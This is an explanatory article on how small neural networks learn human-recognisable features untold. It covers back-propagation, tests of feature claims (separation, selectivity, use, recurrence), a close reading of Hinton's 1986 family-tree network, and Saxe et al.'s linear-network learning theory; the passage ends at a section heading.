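# Human-recognisable features that small neural networks learn untold, and how to check them

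## Hidden units, features and learning without being told

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple elements. A training procedure uses examples to set its adjustable numbers. The people who build a network choose its shape, examples and training procedure, but not what its elements come to respond to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that designers specify how such models learn, but not what they learn.

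An element inside a trained network sometimes matches a distinction that people have a word for. In the best-known early case, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a network in 1986 on the relationships in two family trees. Some of its inner elements came to mark nationality, generation and branch of the family, although nobody had supplied those categories. The search for such matches is now part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers often report a match with a sentence like "this unit encodes generation", which can mean several different things.

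### Units, weights and hidden units

Each element of a network is a *unit*. It takes in numbers from other units and gives out a single number, its *activity*. Every connection between two units has a *weight*, an adjustable strength that may be positive or negative. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, sets out the usual arithmetic. The unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight on its connection and adds up the products, together with a constant of its own called the bias, to get a total input:

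x = b + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

It then passes the total through a fixed curve, commonly the logistic function:

y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A total input of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, an input of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and an input of −2.2 gives about 0.1. Activities change with every input to the network, while the weights, which hold whatever the network has learned, change only in training.

Units usually stand in layers. The experimenter sets the activities of the input layer and reads the answer from the output layer. Any units in between are *hidden units*, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) defines as units whose desired activities the task does not specify. Perceptrons, an older kind of network, also had units between input and output, but their designers fixed the incoming connections by hand, so those units learned nothing.

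*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a book chapter of that year by the same three authors, points out that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and must rely on the coding it gets from outside. That coding often fails even on tiny problems. For example, suppose an output unit should switch on when its two inputs agree (both 1 or both 0) and stay off when they differ, and that it switches on whenever its total input, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, is above zero. The two "on" cases require b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two "off" cases require w₁ + b ≤ 0 and w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b can satisfy both. Adding a layer of hidden units between input and output solves the problem.

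Training sets the weights, and the standard method is *back-propagation*. The experimenter starts from small random weights, presents an input and compares the network's output with the desired one. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired output activities, E = ½Σ(y − d)². A forward pass computes all the activities, layer by layer. A backward pass then calculates how the error would change if each activity rose slightly. For an output unit this rate is y − d. For a hidden unit it is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight on the connection between them. The procedure uses these rates to calculate how each weight affects the error, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this over the whole set of examples, often hundreds of times. The starting weights are random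 because two hidden units with the same connections and the same weights would always receive identical corrections and so remain identical. A *run* is one complete training from one set of random starting weights.

### Codes that give nothing away

The example from here on is an invented network that represents four people. Ada is Cleo's mother and Ben is Dan's father; the two families are unrelated. The network has four input units, three hidden units and four output units. Given one person, it must switch on the output unit for that person's parent or child: Cleo for Ada, Ada for Cleo, Dan for Ben and Ben for Dan.

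The input is *one-hot*, with a separate input unit for each person. Ada is 1000, Ben is 0100, and so on. Any two of these codes differ in exactly two places, so no pair of people starts out more alike than any other. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, compares such a code to the words of a language, whose sounds and spellings reveal very little about which meanings are close. The code deliberately leaves out the cues to age and sex that a photograph would contain, because a hidden unit might merely pass them on. If a one-hot network ends up treating Ada and Ben alike, the likeness arose inside the network. The code also makes the first hidden layer easier to interpret. Only one input unit is active at a time, so each hidden unit in that layer receives its bias plus a single weight, and its list of incoming weights shows how it responds to each person.

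Three hidden units for four people make a *bottleneck*, a layer with fewer units than there are items. The network cannot set aside one unit for each person, so people have to share units, but a bottleneck does not guarantee that they share them sensibly. A single unit could distinguish Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan by having a different level of activity for each, without grouping any of them.

In a *local representation*, each item has its own unit. In a *distributed representation*, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) illustrates the appeal of the distributed kind with a network that represents chimpanzees and gorillas by similar patterns. When training adjusts the weights to store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, the same adjustment changes what the network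 produces for gorillas. If each animal had its own unit, the gorilla's connections would stay the same, and the network would need an extra mechanism to generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas.

Whether a code is local or distributed depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. Hinton's 1989 survey calls this dependence a source of much confusion. A unit that is active for both Ada and Ben is part of a distributed code for Ada, but the same unit is a local code relative to the word "parent".

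### In what sense nobody supervises

A network that learns to represent generations on its own is still doing supervised learning, as the field uses the term. *Supervised* learning means that a teacher supplies the desired output for each input, and the four-person network is trained this way, as the family-tree network was. But the teacher supplies no targets for the hidden units. No training example contains the word "parent", and the error formula has no term for generation.

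The answers still contain this information implicitly. Ada's answer is a child and Cleo's is a parent, and a network that gets both right must somehow have learned that structure. So the experimenter's choice of questions and answers shapes what the network can learn, even when the experimenter names no feature.

*Unsupervised* learning, in the strict sense, uses inputs without answers. Hinton's *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience* (1992) describes most such methods as balancing the information needed to describe the hidden activities against the information needed to correct the input reconstructed from them. In one method, competitive learning, each hidden unit comes to represent a cluster of similar inputs. Given only the four one-hot codes, it could never find generations, because all pairs of codes are equally similar and so form no clusters. In the four-person network, the distinction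 between generations comes only from the answers.

*Self-supervised* learning lies in between. There are right answers, but they come from the data, so no teacher has to write them. One example, from Hinton's article, is a network that must reproduce its input as its output. Another is predicting the next word of a text, which is how large language models get the first and longest part of their training. Here too, the training data specify what the network should output but not which features its hidden units should learn.

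### Features and labels

A *feature* is a distinction among the inputs that is reflected in activity inside the network. Hinton proposed this reading in 1986 to avoid awkward questions about whether a network really understands what "old" means. He suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying that its activity means the person is old. The unit then divides everybody into two subsets, although this clean division is an idealisation because graded activities leave borderline cases. A feature may also lie along a *direction* across several units, where a weighted sum of their activities makes a distinction that no single unit makes alone.

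Other writers use "feature" differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things researchers call features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the confusion to using one word for both a component inside the model and a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. It is clearer to distinguish the unit or direction, the division it registers, and the *label*, the human word an observer later gives that division.

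A unit's label nearly always implies more than the unit's grouping of people can support. If a unit separates Ada and Ben from Cleo and Dan, the labels "generation", "has a child" and "over forty" might all fit, and the unit's activities alone are not enough to decide between them.

### Four claims in one sentence

The table gives the activities of four possible hidden units for each of the four people. The names on the left are labels of the kind just described.

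| Hidden unit | Ada (parent) | Ben (parent) | Cleo (Ada's child) | Dan (Ben's child) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation unit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mixed unit | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Family unit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Crossed unit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In its weakest sense, "this unit encodes generation" means only that the unit's activity differs between the labelled groups (*separation*). The generation unit and the mixed unit both pass, since each is more active for either parent than for either child. Researchers can test for separation directly with recorded activities or with a *probe*, a separate small classifier trained to read the label from the network's activity. With one-hot inputs, they can also use the incoming weights of the first hidden layer. When there are few items, a unit can easily pass by chance. If a unit's four incoming weights are set at random,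 then even before training there is a one in three chance that the parents' weights are both higher or both lower than the children's. For 24 people in two groups of twelve, the equivalent chance is less than one in a million.

*Selectivity* is the claim that the unit responds to the labelled distinction and to little else. Here the mixed unit fails. Its average activity is 0.75 for parents and 0.25 for children, a gap of 0.5, but it also averages 0.65 for Ada's family and 0.35 for Ben's, a gap of 0.3. Somebody who sorted the people only by generation would never notice. The evidence is again a record of activities or weights, sorted this time by every rival distinction the observer can think of, and the test is only as good as that list. Some rivals cannot be told apart with the data at hand. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives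 the example of a picture collection in which the basketballs happen to be the only orange objects, so that a direction labelled "basketball" may register nothing but orange. The cure is to add cases in which the two come apart. (He also reports a looser use of "selectivity", for units that merely respond differently to different classes. That is separation in the sense used here.)

*Use* is the claim that the network's answers depend on the feature in the way the label predicts. Suppose the three hidden units are the generation unit, the family unit and the crossed unit, and training has left every outgoing weight of the generation unit at zero. The generation unit separates parents from children perfectly and selectively, but the network's answers do not depend on it. The family and crossed units together identify each person and produce all the answers.

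To find this out, we have to interfere with the unit. *Ablation* removes it or fixes its value. *Patching* replaces its activity for one input with the activity recorded for another, which allows a more precise test. For example, we can present Ada but set the generation unit to 0.1, its value for Cleo. If the network uses the unit as a marker of generation, the hidden layer now describes a child in Ada's family, and the answer should change from Cleo to Ada. In the network just described, it stays Cleo. The answer could also become nonsense, which would mean that the unit matters, but in a way the label didn't predict. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for brains and machines, saying that decoding can show that information is present in a convenient format, but not that the system uses it. Freiesleben says that a unit represents a concept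 only if it both becomes active with the concept and plays the concept's part in the prediction.

*Recurrence* is the claim that the feature comes back when the network is trained again. Suppose that in one run the network develops a generation unit and a family unit and relies on both. A second run, from new random weights, produces the family unit, the crossed unit and a duplicate of the family unit. It answers all four questions correctly using an equally simple rule, which is to keep the family value and flip the crossed one. But each of its hidden units averages 0.5 for both parents and children. No weighted sum of the units can separate the two groups either, because the parents are the people for whom the family and crossed units agree, and the children are those for whom they differ. Generation was therefore a real and useful feature of the first run that did not recur in the second.

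Only retraining tests recurrence directly, and one pair of runs gives little evidence of how often a feature returns. A related term is "universality", which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) explains as the question of whether features found in one model and task exist in other models and tasks. Recurrence is a weaker condition, since the network's design and its examples stay the same and only the starting weights change.

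For simplified networks, mathematical theory can predict which divisions the examples favour whatever the starting weights, and so which features should recur. Training penalties, extra terms in the error that push a network towards simpler weights or sparser activity, mainly affect how selective units are. They can make units easier to label, but an unpenalised network trained on the same examples may be organised quite differently. Correct answers on a *held-out test*, which uses cases kept out of training, are good evidence that a network has learned some regularity that extends beyond its examples, but they don't show which unit carries it, or whether any single unit does.

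## Reading the weights of the 1986 family-tree network

The family-tree network was a test of whether back-propagation could find useful internal codes for people who enter the network only as arbitrary symbols. Hinton describes it in full in his 1986 conference paper, and Rumelhart and colleagues describe it more briefly in *Nature* the same year. Both papers present a drawing of the trained network's weights as their evidence that hidden units came to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family.

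### Two matching families

The English family has 12 members. Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria. Andrew and Christine also have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria marries James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur marries Margaret and Jennifer marries Charles, and neither couple has children. The Italian family has exactly the same structure. The table gives each Italian in brackets after the matching English person. "Left" and "right" are positions in the printed tree.

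| Generation | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | Christopher (Roberto), Penelope (Maria) | Andrew (Pierro), Christine (Francesca) |
| Middle | Arthur (Emilio), Victoria (Lucia), Margaret (Gina) | James (Marco), Jennifer (Angela), Charles (Tomaso) |
| Youngest | Colin (Alfonso), Charlotte (Sophia) | the same two, who descend from both branches |

Twelve relationship words link these people: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother, sister, uncle, aunt, nephew and niece. A question consists of a person and a relationship, such as "Colin has-father", and the network must switch on the output unit for the right person, here James. It works only in this direction, so it cannot take Colin and James and return the relationship. Hinton would have preferred a network that could fill in any one of the three terms, but it would have been larger and slower to train.

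The trees yield 104 questions. Some accounts of the network give 112, which is also correct but is the number of facts.

| Relationships | Questions per family | Facts per family |
|---|---|---|
| husband, wife | 10 | 10 |
| father, mother | 12 | 12 |
| son, daughter | 12 | 12 |
| brother, sister | 6 | 6 |
| nephew, niece | 8 | 8 |
| uncle, aunt | 4 | 8 |
| Total for one family | 52 | 56 |
| Total for both | 104 | 112 |

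The difference between 104 and 112 comes entirely from uncles and aunts. Relatives by marriage count, so Colin and Charlotte each have two uncles (Arthur and Charles) and two aunts (Margaret and Jennifer). "Colin has-aunt" is one question with two correct answers, and the network has to switch on both output units. The question becomes two facts when written as triples of person, relationship and person. The 2012 online course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, presents the task as a set of triples, and Hinton counted 112 of them. The *Nature* paper confusingly calls the 104 questions "triples".

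The 24 people and 12 relationships give 288 possible pairings of a person with a relationship (*Kinship domain (relational)*, Hinton, 1990). Of these, 184, such as Christopher's father, have no answer in the trees, and the training set leaves them out.

### The layers and the training

The input layer has 36 units, one for each of the 24 people and 12 relationships, and two are active at a time. The person inputs feed six hidden units, the *person units*, and the relationship inputs feed six more, the *relationship units*. All 12 hidden units feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each possible answer. Every unit in a group connects to every unit in the group it feeds. This gives 144 + 72 + 144 + 72 + 144 = 576 weights, plus 54 biases if every hidden and output unit has one. Hinton describes his choice of layers as somewhat arbitrary,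 since he wanted only to show that at least one network could do the job.

Each person appears in the network twice, once as an input and once as an output. The six person units encode Colin as the subject of a question, and the six units just below the output layer encode him as an answer. These two codes need not resemble each other. The weight diagram that made the network famous covers only the input codes.

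Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions and kept four back. The weights started as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3. In each *sweep*, the procedure went through all 100 questions, added up the corrections and then changed the weights once. It treated any activity above 0.8 as fully on and any below 0.2 as fully off, because a logistic unit would need infinitely large weights to reach exactly 1 or 0. After each change it also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent. Hinton added this step to make the weights easier to interpret. After 1,500 sweeps the network answered all 100 training questions correctly.

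The figure of 1,500 sweeps may be wrong. The 1990 dataset note gives 500. Melz (1992), in *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy*, rebuilt the network, trained it on all the questions with Hinton's settings, and needed about 15,000 sweeps on average over four runs. Melz reports that Hinton confirmed the published training times were probably wrong. This matters for repeating the experiment, but it does not change what the finished weights look like.

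### How Hinton read the diagram

The published diagram has six blocks, one for each person unit. Each block has two rows of 12 rectangles, and each rectangle shows the weight from one person's input unit. White rectangles are positive weights and black ones are negative, with area proportional to the weight's size. The English people are in the top row, each directly above their Italian counterpart. The inputs have no such order inside the network, but Hinton's layout makes some patterns easy to see. For example, a unit's two rows have opposite colours if the unit registers nationality and look alike if it doesn't.

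Because the input is one-hot, a unit's 24 weights in the diagram rank all 24 people by how strongly they activate it. The activities themselves also depend on the biases, which the diagram leaves out. For example, a weight of 2 produces an activity of about 0.88 if the bias is 0, but about 0.27 if the bias is −3.

Three blocks have patterns that Hinton could name:

- Unit 1 has positive weights from the English people and negative weights from the Italians. It registers nationality.
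- Unit 2 has large positive weights from the oldest generation, large negative weights from the youngest and weights near zero from the middle one. It registers generation in three values, with an intermediate activity for the middle generation.
- Unit 6 has negative weights from Andrew, Christine, James, Jennifer and Charles, who make up the right branch, and from their Italian counterparts. It registers branch of the family.

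Hinton's 1989 review has the same kind of diagram, with unit 4 as the branch unit. Its account of units 1 and 2 matches that in the 1986 papers.

These patterns are strong evidence of separation. If the 24 weights of a unit were random, they would fall into the order oldest, middle, youngest (or the reverse) about once in 670 million tries. Hinton picked the labels after looking at the weights, but no plausible number of candidate labels could explain a match this unlikely. Picking labels afterwards would be a worry if the match were loose, because an observer with enough labels can always find one that roughly fits. The evidence for the branch label is a little weaker, because it is unclear what the label predicts for Colin and Charlotte.

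The evidence for selectivity is less exact. Hinton says that unit 1 is "primarily" concerned with nationality and that most of the other units ignore it. Neither 1986 paper includes a measure of how completely they ignore it, so the reader has to compare areas of black and white by eye.

Part of the result was guaranteed, because any network that answered correctly had to pass some information about nationality through the bottleneck. Christopher's wife is Penelope and Roberto's wife is Maria, but both questions use the same relationship input. If the person units responded identically to Christopher and Roberto, the network would have to give the same answer to both questions. The same is true of every other English person and their Italian counterpart.

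The network distinguishes English from Italian people mostly through one of its six person units, while most of the others treat counterparts in the two trees alike. It did not need a nationality unit to tell people apart. Even if the six units could only be on or off, they could form 64 patterns, enough to give each of the 24 people an arbitrary one. Because most units treat counterparts alike, Christopher and his Italian counterpart, Roberto, have very similar codes, so what the network learns about one tends to carry over to the other. Hinton concludes that the network exploits the match between the two trees.

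The choice of inputs helped determine that match. Flipping the tree from left to right and swapping the sexes leaves its shape unchanged, with Christopher taking Christine's place and Colin taking Charlotte's. Each English person therefore has two possible Italian counterparts, one straight and one flipped. Hinton's network used the same input for "father" in both families, which matched Christopher with Roberto. Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland (2017), in *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dyamics in Neural Networks*, gave each family its own relationship inputs, so nothing in the training favoured the straight match over the flipped one.

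### Why no person unit marks sex

None of the six person units encodes sex. Hinton calls this "initially surprising", because sex is one of the first things a person would mention when describing a family. He thinks the choice of relationship words probably explains it.

Each of the 12 relationship words fixes the sex of the answer, whoever the question is about. An aunt is always female and a nephew is always male. A second diagram, which shows the weights into the six relationship units, supports this, because one of those units only predicts the sex of the answer.

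The sex of the person in the question never affects which answer is right. Colin and Charlotte, for example, are brother and sister, and the trees contain five questions about each. Four are about their father, mother, uncles and aunts, and have the same answers for both. The fifth differs, but the relationship word settles it, since only Colin has a sister and only Charlotte has a brother. The network could therefore answer all ten questions even if the person units gave Colin and Charlotte the same code.

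Christopher and Penelope have the same son and daughter, but only he has a wife and only she has a husband. Going through the trees question by question shows that a man and a woman of the same nationality, generation and branch never have different answers to the same question. Training changes weights only to reduce errors, and a unit encoding sex among the person units would not have reduced any.

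Hinton predicted from this that including a word such as "spouse" in the list would have put more pressure on the network to encode the sex of the person in the question. "Christopher has-spouse" must give Penelope and "Penelope has-spouse" must give Christopher, so the couple could no longer share a code. "Sibling" would do the same for Colin and Charlotte. The 1986 paper reports no training run with such a word, but the prediction makes the explanation testable, unlike the labels on units 1, 2 and 6 as they stand. It also implies that the features reflect the questions in the training set as much as the people in the trees.

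The six units just below the output layer must carry the sex of the answer in some form, because "Victoria has-son" must switch on Colin's output unit and "Victoria has-daughter" must switch on Charlotte's. Neither 1986 paper shows the weights of these six units.

### From features to answers

Features of the person in the question are useful only if later layers can turn them into features of the answer. Hinton calls this kind of step a *micro-inference*. His 1989 review gives two examples: a middle-aged person's father is old, and an Italian's father is Italian. The second rule applies to all six "has-father" questions in the Italian tree. A network with few units needs much less capacity to learn rules like this than to store every fact separately.

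The relationship words also break down into features. Six require a male answer and six a female one. Four keep the generation the same (husband, wife, brother, sister), four go up a generation (father, mother, uncle, aunt) and four go down (son, daughter, nephew, niece). Hinton and colleagues give the typical rule that if the person is of generation three and the relationship requires an answer one generation up, the answer is of generation two.

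For some questions, such as who Arthur's father is, the named features are enough to determine the answer. Arthur is English, in the middle generation and in the left branch. "Father" means a man one generation up, and the parents of anyone in the middle generation are in the same branch as their child. The answer must therefore be an English man in the oldest generation of the left branch, and only Christopher fits.

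"Colin has-aunt", the example both 1986 papers use to illustrate the trained network, is harder. Colin is English and in the youngest generation, and an aunt is a woman one generation up, so the candidates are the three English women of the middle generation: Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer. Margaret and Jennifer are his aunts, but Victoria is his mother. Knowing the branch doesn't separate the aunts from the mother, because Margaret and Victoria are both in the left branch and Jennifer is in the right.

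The network still learned to answer such questions, so it must encode some further distinction. One candidate is whether a person has children. Of the three women, only Victoria has children, so this feature would separate the two aunts from her.

The person units need an extra distinction too. Nationality, generation and branch put Victoria and Margaret in the same group, although Victoria is married to James and Margaret to Arthur. They also put James and Charles together, although James is married to Victoria and Charles to Jennifer. These are the only pairs within each family that the network must separate to answer the questions but that the three named features do not separate. Both people in each pair are the same sex, so a sex unit would not have helped here either. A feature for having children would separate both pairs, and so would one for being born into the family rather than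 marrying into it.

The missing distinction could lie in the units that Hinton did not label, or in small differences between weights that look alike in the diagram. For example, unit 2 might respond slightly more to Victoria than to Margaret. Either way, the units encode more than the three named features. In each family, 26 of the 52 questions have an answer in the oldest or youngest generation, where nationality, generation, branch and sex always identify one person. The other 26 have answers in the middle generation, where those four features sometimes fit two people.

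The micro-inferences are less well documented than the features. They would take place mainly in the central layer, and neither 1986 paper shows the weights into or out of that layer. Hinton describes how a unit could carry out a micro-inference but does not identify a unit in the trained network that does so.

Hinton compares the way features and rules could develop together to the history of chemistry. Chemists had to group very different-looking substances as acids, salts and bases before they could state general laws about them. Rough definitions let them draft laws, and apparent exceptions to those laws helped them refine the definitions. In the network, training adjusts the person units and the later layers at the same time, so each can adapt to the other. Hinton notes that the analogy is limited, because scientists would not normally be satisfied with a very large number of statistical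 "laws" that take heavy computation to apply.

### Four held-out questions

Hinton kept four questions out of training to check whether the network had learned more than a list of answers. Reports of the result differ. According to the *Nature* paper, the network got all four right. The conference paper reports two runs from different random starting weights, one with four right and one with three. In the 2012 course, Hinton said that he had repeated the test several times and that the network got two or three of the four right. The course slides give a figure of about three-quarters.

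In the conference paper, an answer counted as correct only if the right output unit had an activity above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (Quinlan, 1990) observes that a network is extremely unlikely to get all 24 output units right by chance. The 2012 slides similarly describe three-quarters correct as good for a choice among 24 people. Someone guessing one person at random each time would get at least two out of four right only about 1% of the time.

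Random guessing is a low standard, though. A network that had learned only the nationality, generation and sex of the answer would have at most three candidates to choose from. If it picked one of three at random, it would get two or more of the four questions right about 40 per cent of the time. Four questions are also too few to measure a success rate. A network that could answer only half of all unseen questions would still get all four right about one time in 16.

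The test rules out one simple explanation, that the network merely learned which answers tend to go with which people. Such a network would do badly on the held-out questions, because the person in each one had never appeared with the correct answer in training and had often appeared with other answers. To answer correctly, the network has to use how the facts relate to each other. For example, if Colin's father is James and his mother is Victoria, then in these families James's wife must be Victoria.

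A system can do well on held-out questions without nationality, generation and branch units, so a network's success does not show that it needs them. Quinlan gave the same task to FOIL, a program that learns explicit logical rules and has no hidden units. Over 20 random choices of four held-out questions, FOIL got 78 out of 80 right, against seven out of eight across Hinton's two runs. Those scores are too close to rank the two methods, because a system with FOIL's success rate would make at least one mistake in eight questions about 18 per cent of the time.

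Success also doesn't prove that the network reasons from one family to the other. Melz points out that a network might infer that Sophia is Alfonso's sister from a general rule (a sister is a female of about the same age) without using what it had learned about Colin and Charlotte. Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012), in *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, criticise Hinton's test for using unsuitable questions and for lacking a control condition that could show whether the network was making inferences by analogy. They report that their own experiment, which addressed both problems, supports his conclusion more strongly than his results did.

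A detail of Hinton's results also favours shared structure. On all four held-out questions, the network tended slightly to activate the matching person in the other family. We would expect this error if counterparts share most of their code and differ mainly in one unit, but not if the network had memorised two unrelated sets of answers.

The results were sensitive to the details of training. In Melz's reconstruction, the network got three of four held-out Italian questions right with weight decay and none right without it.

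### What the weights leave open

The 1986 papers label four of the network's 30 hidden units, three person units and one relationship unit. The two diagrams in the conference paper show 216 of the 576 weights. These are all in the first layer of connections, where one-hot inputs make weights easy to interpret. The method does not work for the central layer. Each unit there receives graded activities from 12 others at once, so you can tell little from a single weight about which questions activate the unit.

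The papers also make a causal claim about how the network uses these features, which the diagram doesn't support because it shows only what activates each unit. According to the *Nature* paper, the network generalises correctly "because the hidden features capture the underlying structure" of the task, and the 1989 review makes a similar claim.

All the network's information about the person in a question passes through the six person units. Weight decay also shrinks any weight that does not help to reduce the error, so large weights probably do help. This indirect evidence makes it almost certain that unit 1 affects the network's answers. To test whether the network uses unit 1 as a marker of nationality, an experimenter could patch it, asking for Christopher's wife while giving unit 1 the activity it has for Roberto. If the label is right and the other units ignore nationality, the answer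 should change from Penelope to Maria. Neither 1986 paper reports such an experiment.

It is also an open question whether the same features appear each time the network is trained. Hinton trained it twice and reported test scores for both runs, but he published the weights from only one. The second run is therefore evidence only that good performance recurs. *Learning by back-propagating*, an undated hobby replication by jerryy33, reports units for nationality and noisier units for generation, along with weights that had no clear interpretation.

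Hinton wanted to claim that the training examples implicitly contain the information about how to generalise, and that the network had correctly extracted it. He did not, because the claim would require a general theory of how to generalise from a set of examples, whatever their subject. He knew of no such theory, so he could show only that the learning procedure gave sensible results in particular cases.

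## What mathematics predicts about which features appear

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) presents a theory of which features a simplified kind of network should learn from a set of examples.

In a *linear* network, each unit passes on its total input unchanged, without applying a logistic curve. If W₁ is the table of weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the table of weights out of it, an input x produces the hidden activities W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. The single table W₂W₁ would give the same output, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. But it does change how the network learns, and the equations describing that learning are simple enough to solve exactly.

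### Strong distinctions come first

Saxe and colleagues use a worked example with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The two animals can move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has a property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The network receives a one-hot code for an item and must produce that item's properties.

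Write the correct answers as a table Y, with a row for each property, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the item has the property. The *singular value decomposition* rewrites any such table as a sum of simple patterns:

Y = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, v is a grouping of the items, u is the profile of properties that goes with that grouping, and s, the *singular value*, is the pattern's strength. The pattern's entry for a property and an item is s times the property's value in u times the item's value in v. For example, one grouping has the value ½ for each of the two animals and −½ for each of the two plants. Its profile is positive for moving, flying and swimming, negative for roots, bark and petals, and zero for growing.

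The strengths come from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, two items of the same kingdom share two, and an animal and a plant share one. For the grouping that treats all four items alike, the canary's counts add to 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. For animals against plants, the plants' counts are subtracted, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For canary against salmon, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1. The singular values are the square roots of these sums.

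| Distinction | Singular value | Learning time with a hidden layer | Learning time without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all four alike) | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 3.0τ | 7.9τ |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 4.3τ | 7.5τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |

The learning times follow from how training strengthens each pattern. Let a be the strength that the network has given a pattern so far, which is the product of the pattern's strengths in W₁ and W₂. Back-propagation corrects each layer in proportion to the pattern's strength in the other layer, so a pattern that is weak in both grows very slowly at first. If the two layers start out equal,

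τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The solution is an S-shaped curve, with a long flat start, a rapid rise and a levelling off at s. To climb from a small starting strength ε to within ε of s takes about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

The table uses ε = 0.001. Dividing by s makes the network learn strong distinctions first. Without a hidden layer the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and the time is τ ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s. Such a network learns everything at about the same time. (Saxe and colleagues multiply their whole table by a constant, which shortens the times but keeps the order.)

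The theory also predicts temporary mistakes during training. In this example, the network's output for whether a salmon can fly rises to about 0.38 at 2.6τ and then falls back to 0. At the peak, the network has mostly learned that the salmon is a living thing and an animal, but has barely begun to distinguish the salmon from the canary.

Saxe and colleagues prove the ordering for a whole class of data, in which properties pass down the branches of a family tree of species and occasionally change on the way. Broad distinctions then always have larger singular values than fine ones, so the network learns them earlier. Distinctions that cut across the hierarchy, such as male and female, can get groupings of their own. In noisy data, a distinction may be too weak for the network to learn at all. Suppose that Kₒ items out of Nₒ form a category with K_f properties out of N_f. Each of those properties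 has probability p of occurring in a member, and probability q everywhere else. The network finds the category only if

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1.

If there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties and the first term is 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties scores about 1.26, which is just enough.

These results assume small random starting weights, slow training and uncorrelated inputs, as one-hot codes roughly are. They do not directly cover Hinton's family-tree network, because its task requires the person and the relationship to interact. A linear network only adds their separate contributions, so changing "father" to "mother" would shift its output by the same amount for every person. The theory can still explain why a network should learn distinctions that many of its answers share, such as generation, before those that matter for only a few.

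### The same network with different units

The theory predicts much less about individual units. The hidden activities of any trained linear network can be rotated by a matrix R, where RᵀR is the identity, without changing the network's output. Replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ gives the output W₂RᵀRW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x. However, the individual hidden units may then respond completely differently.

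In the exact solution, the hidden layer's weights are W₁ = R√A Vᵀ, where V holds the groupings and A the strengths learned so far. The data determine A and V, but R depends on the random starting weights. The table shows two resulting versions of a network with two hidden units. In the first, one unit encodes the kingdom and the other separates canary from salmon. The second version rotates them by 45 degrees.

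| Hidden unit | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated unit A | 0.97 | −0.03 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Rotated unit B | −0.03 | 0.97 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

Someone examining the rotated network would probably label its units "canary" and "salmon" and report that it had no unit for animals. Yet both networks learned the same two distinctions and give the same answers.

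A penalty on the sum of squared weights is the same for both versions. Because the inputs are one-hot, the numbers in the table are also the incoming weights, and their squares add up to 2.73 in each version. The outgoing weights rotate in the same way, so the sum of their squares doesn't change either. Weight decay is equivalent to this penalty, so in a linear network it could not explain why nationality ended up mostly in one of Hinton's six person units rather than across all of them.

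Rotation preserves the similarity between the hidden patterns for any two items, calculated by multiplying their activities unit by unit and adding the results. Saxe and colleagues trained two networks on the same data from different small random weights. The units responded differently in each, but the tables of similarities were nearly identical. When the networks started from large random weights, the similarities differed too. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, describe a 2025 analysis by Braun and colleagues which found that linear networks with the same function can have unrelated similarities, but that a penalty on the weights makes the similarities unique. Small starting weights or a weight penalty can therefore help make the same similarities recur across networks, although neither determines what individual units respond to.

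When singular values are equal, the theory doesn't fully determine which distinctions the network will learn. Canary versus salmon and oak versus rose both have strength 1, so the theory is equally consistent with a distinction that groups the canary with the oak and the salmon with the rose. It predicts that the network will learn to tell the two animals apart and the two plants apart, but not that it will use a separate distinction for each pair.

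### How a curve in each unit breaks the tie

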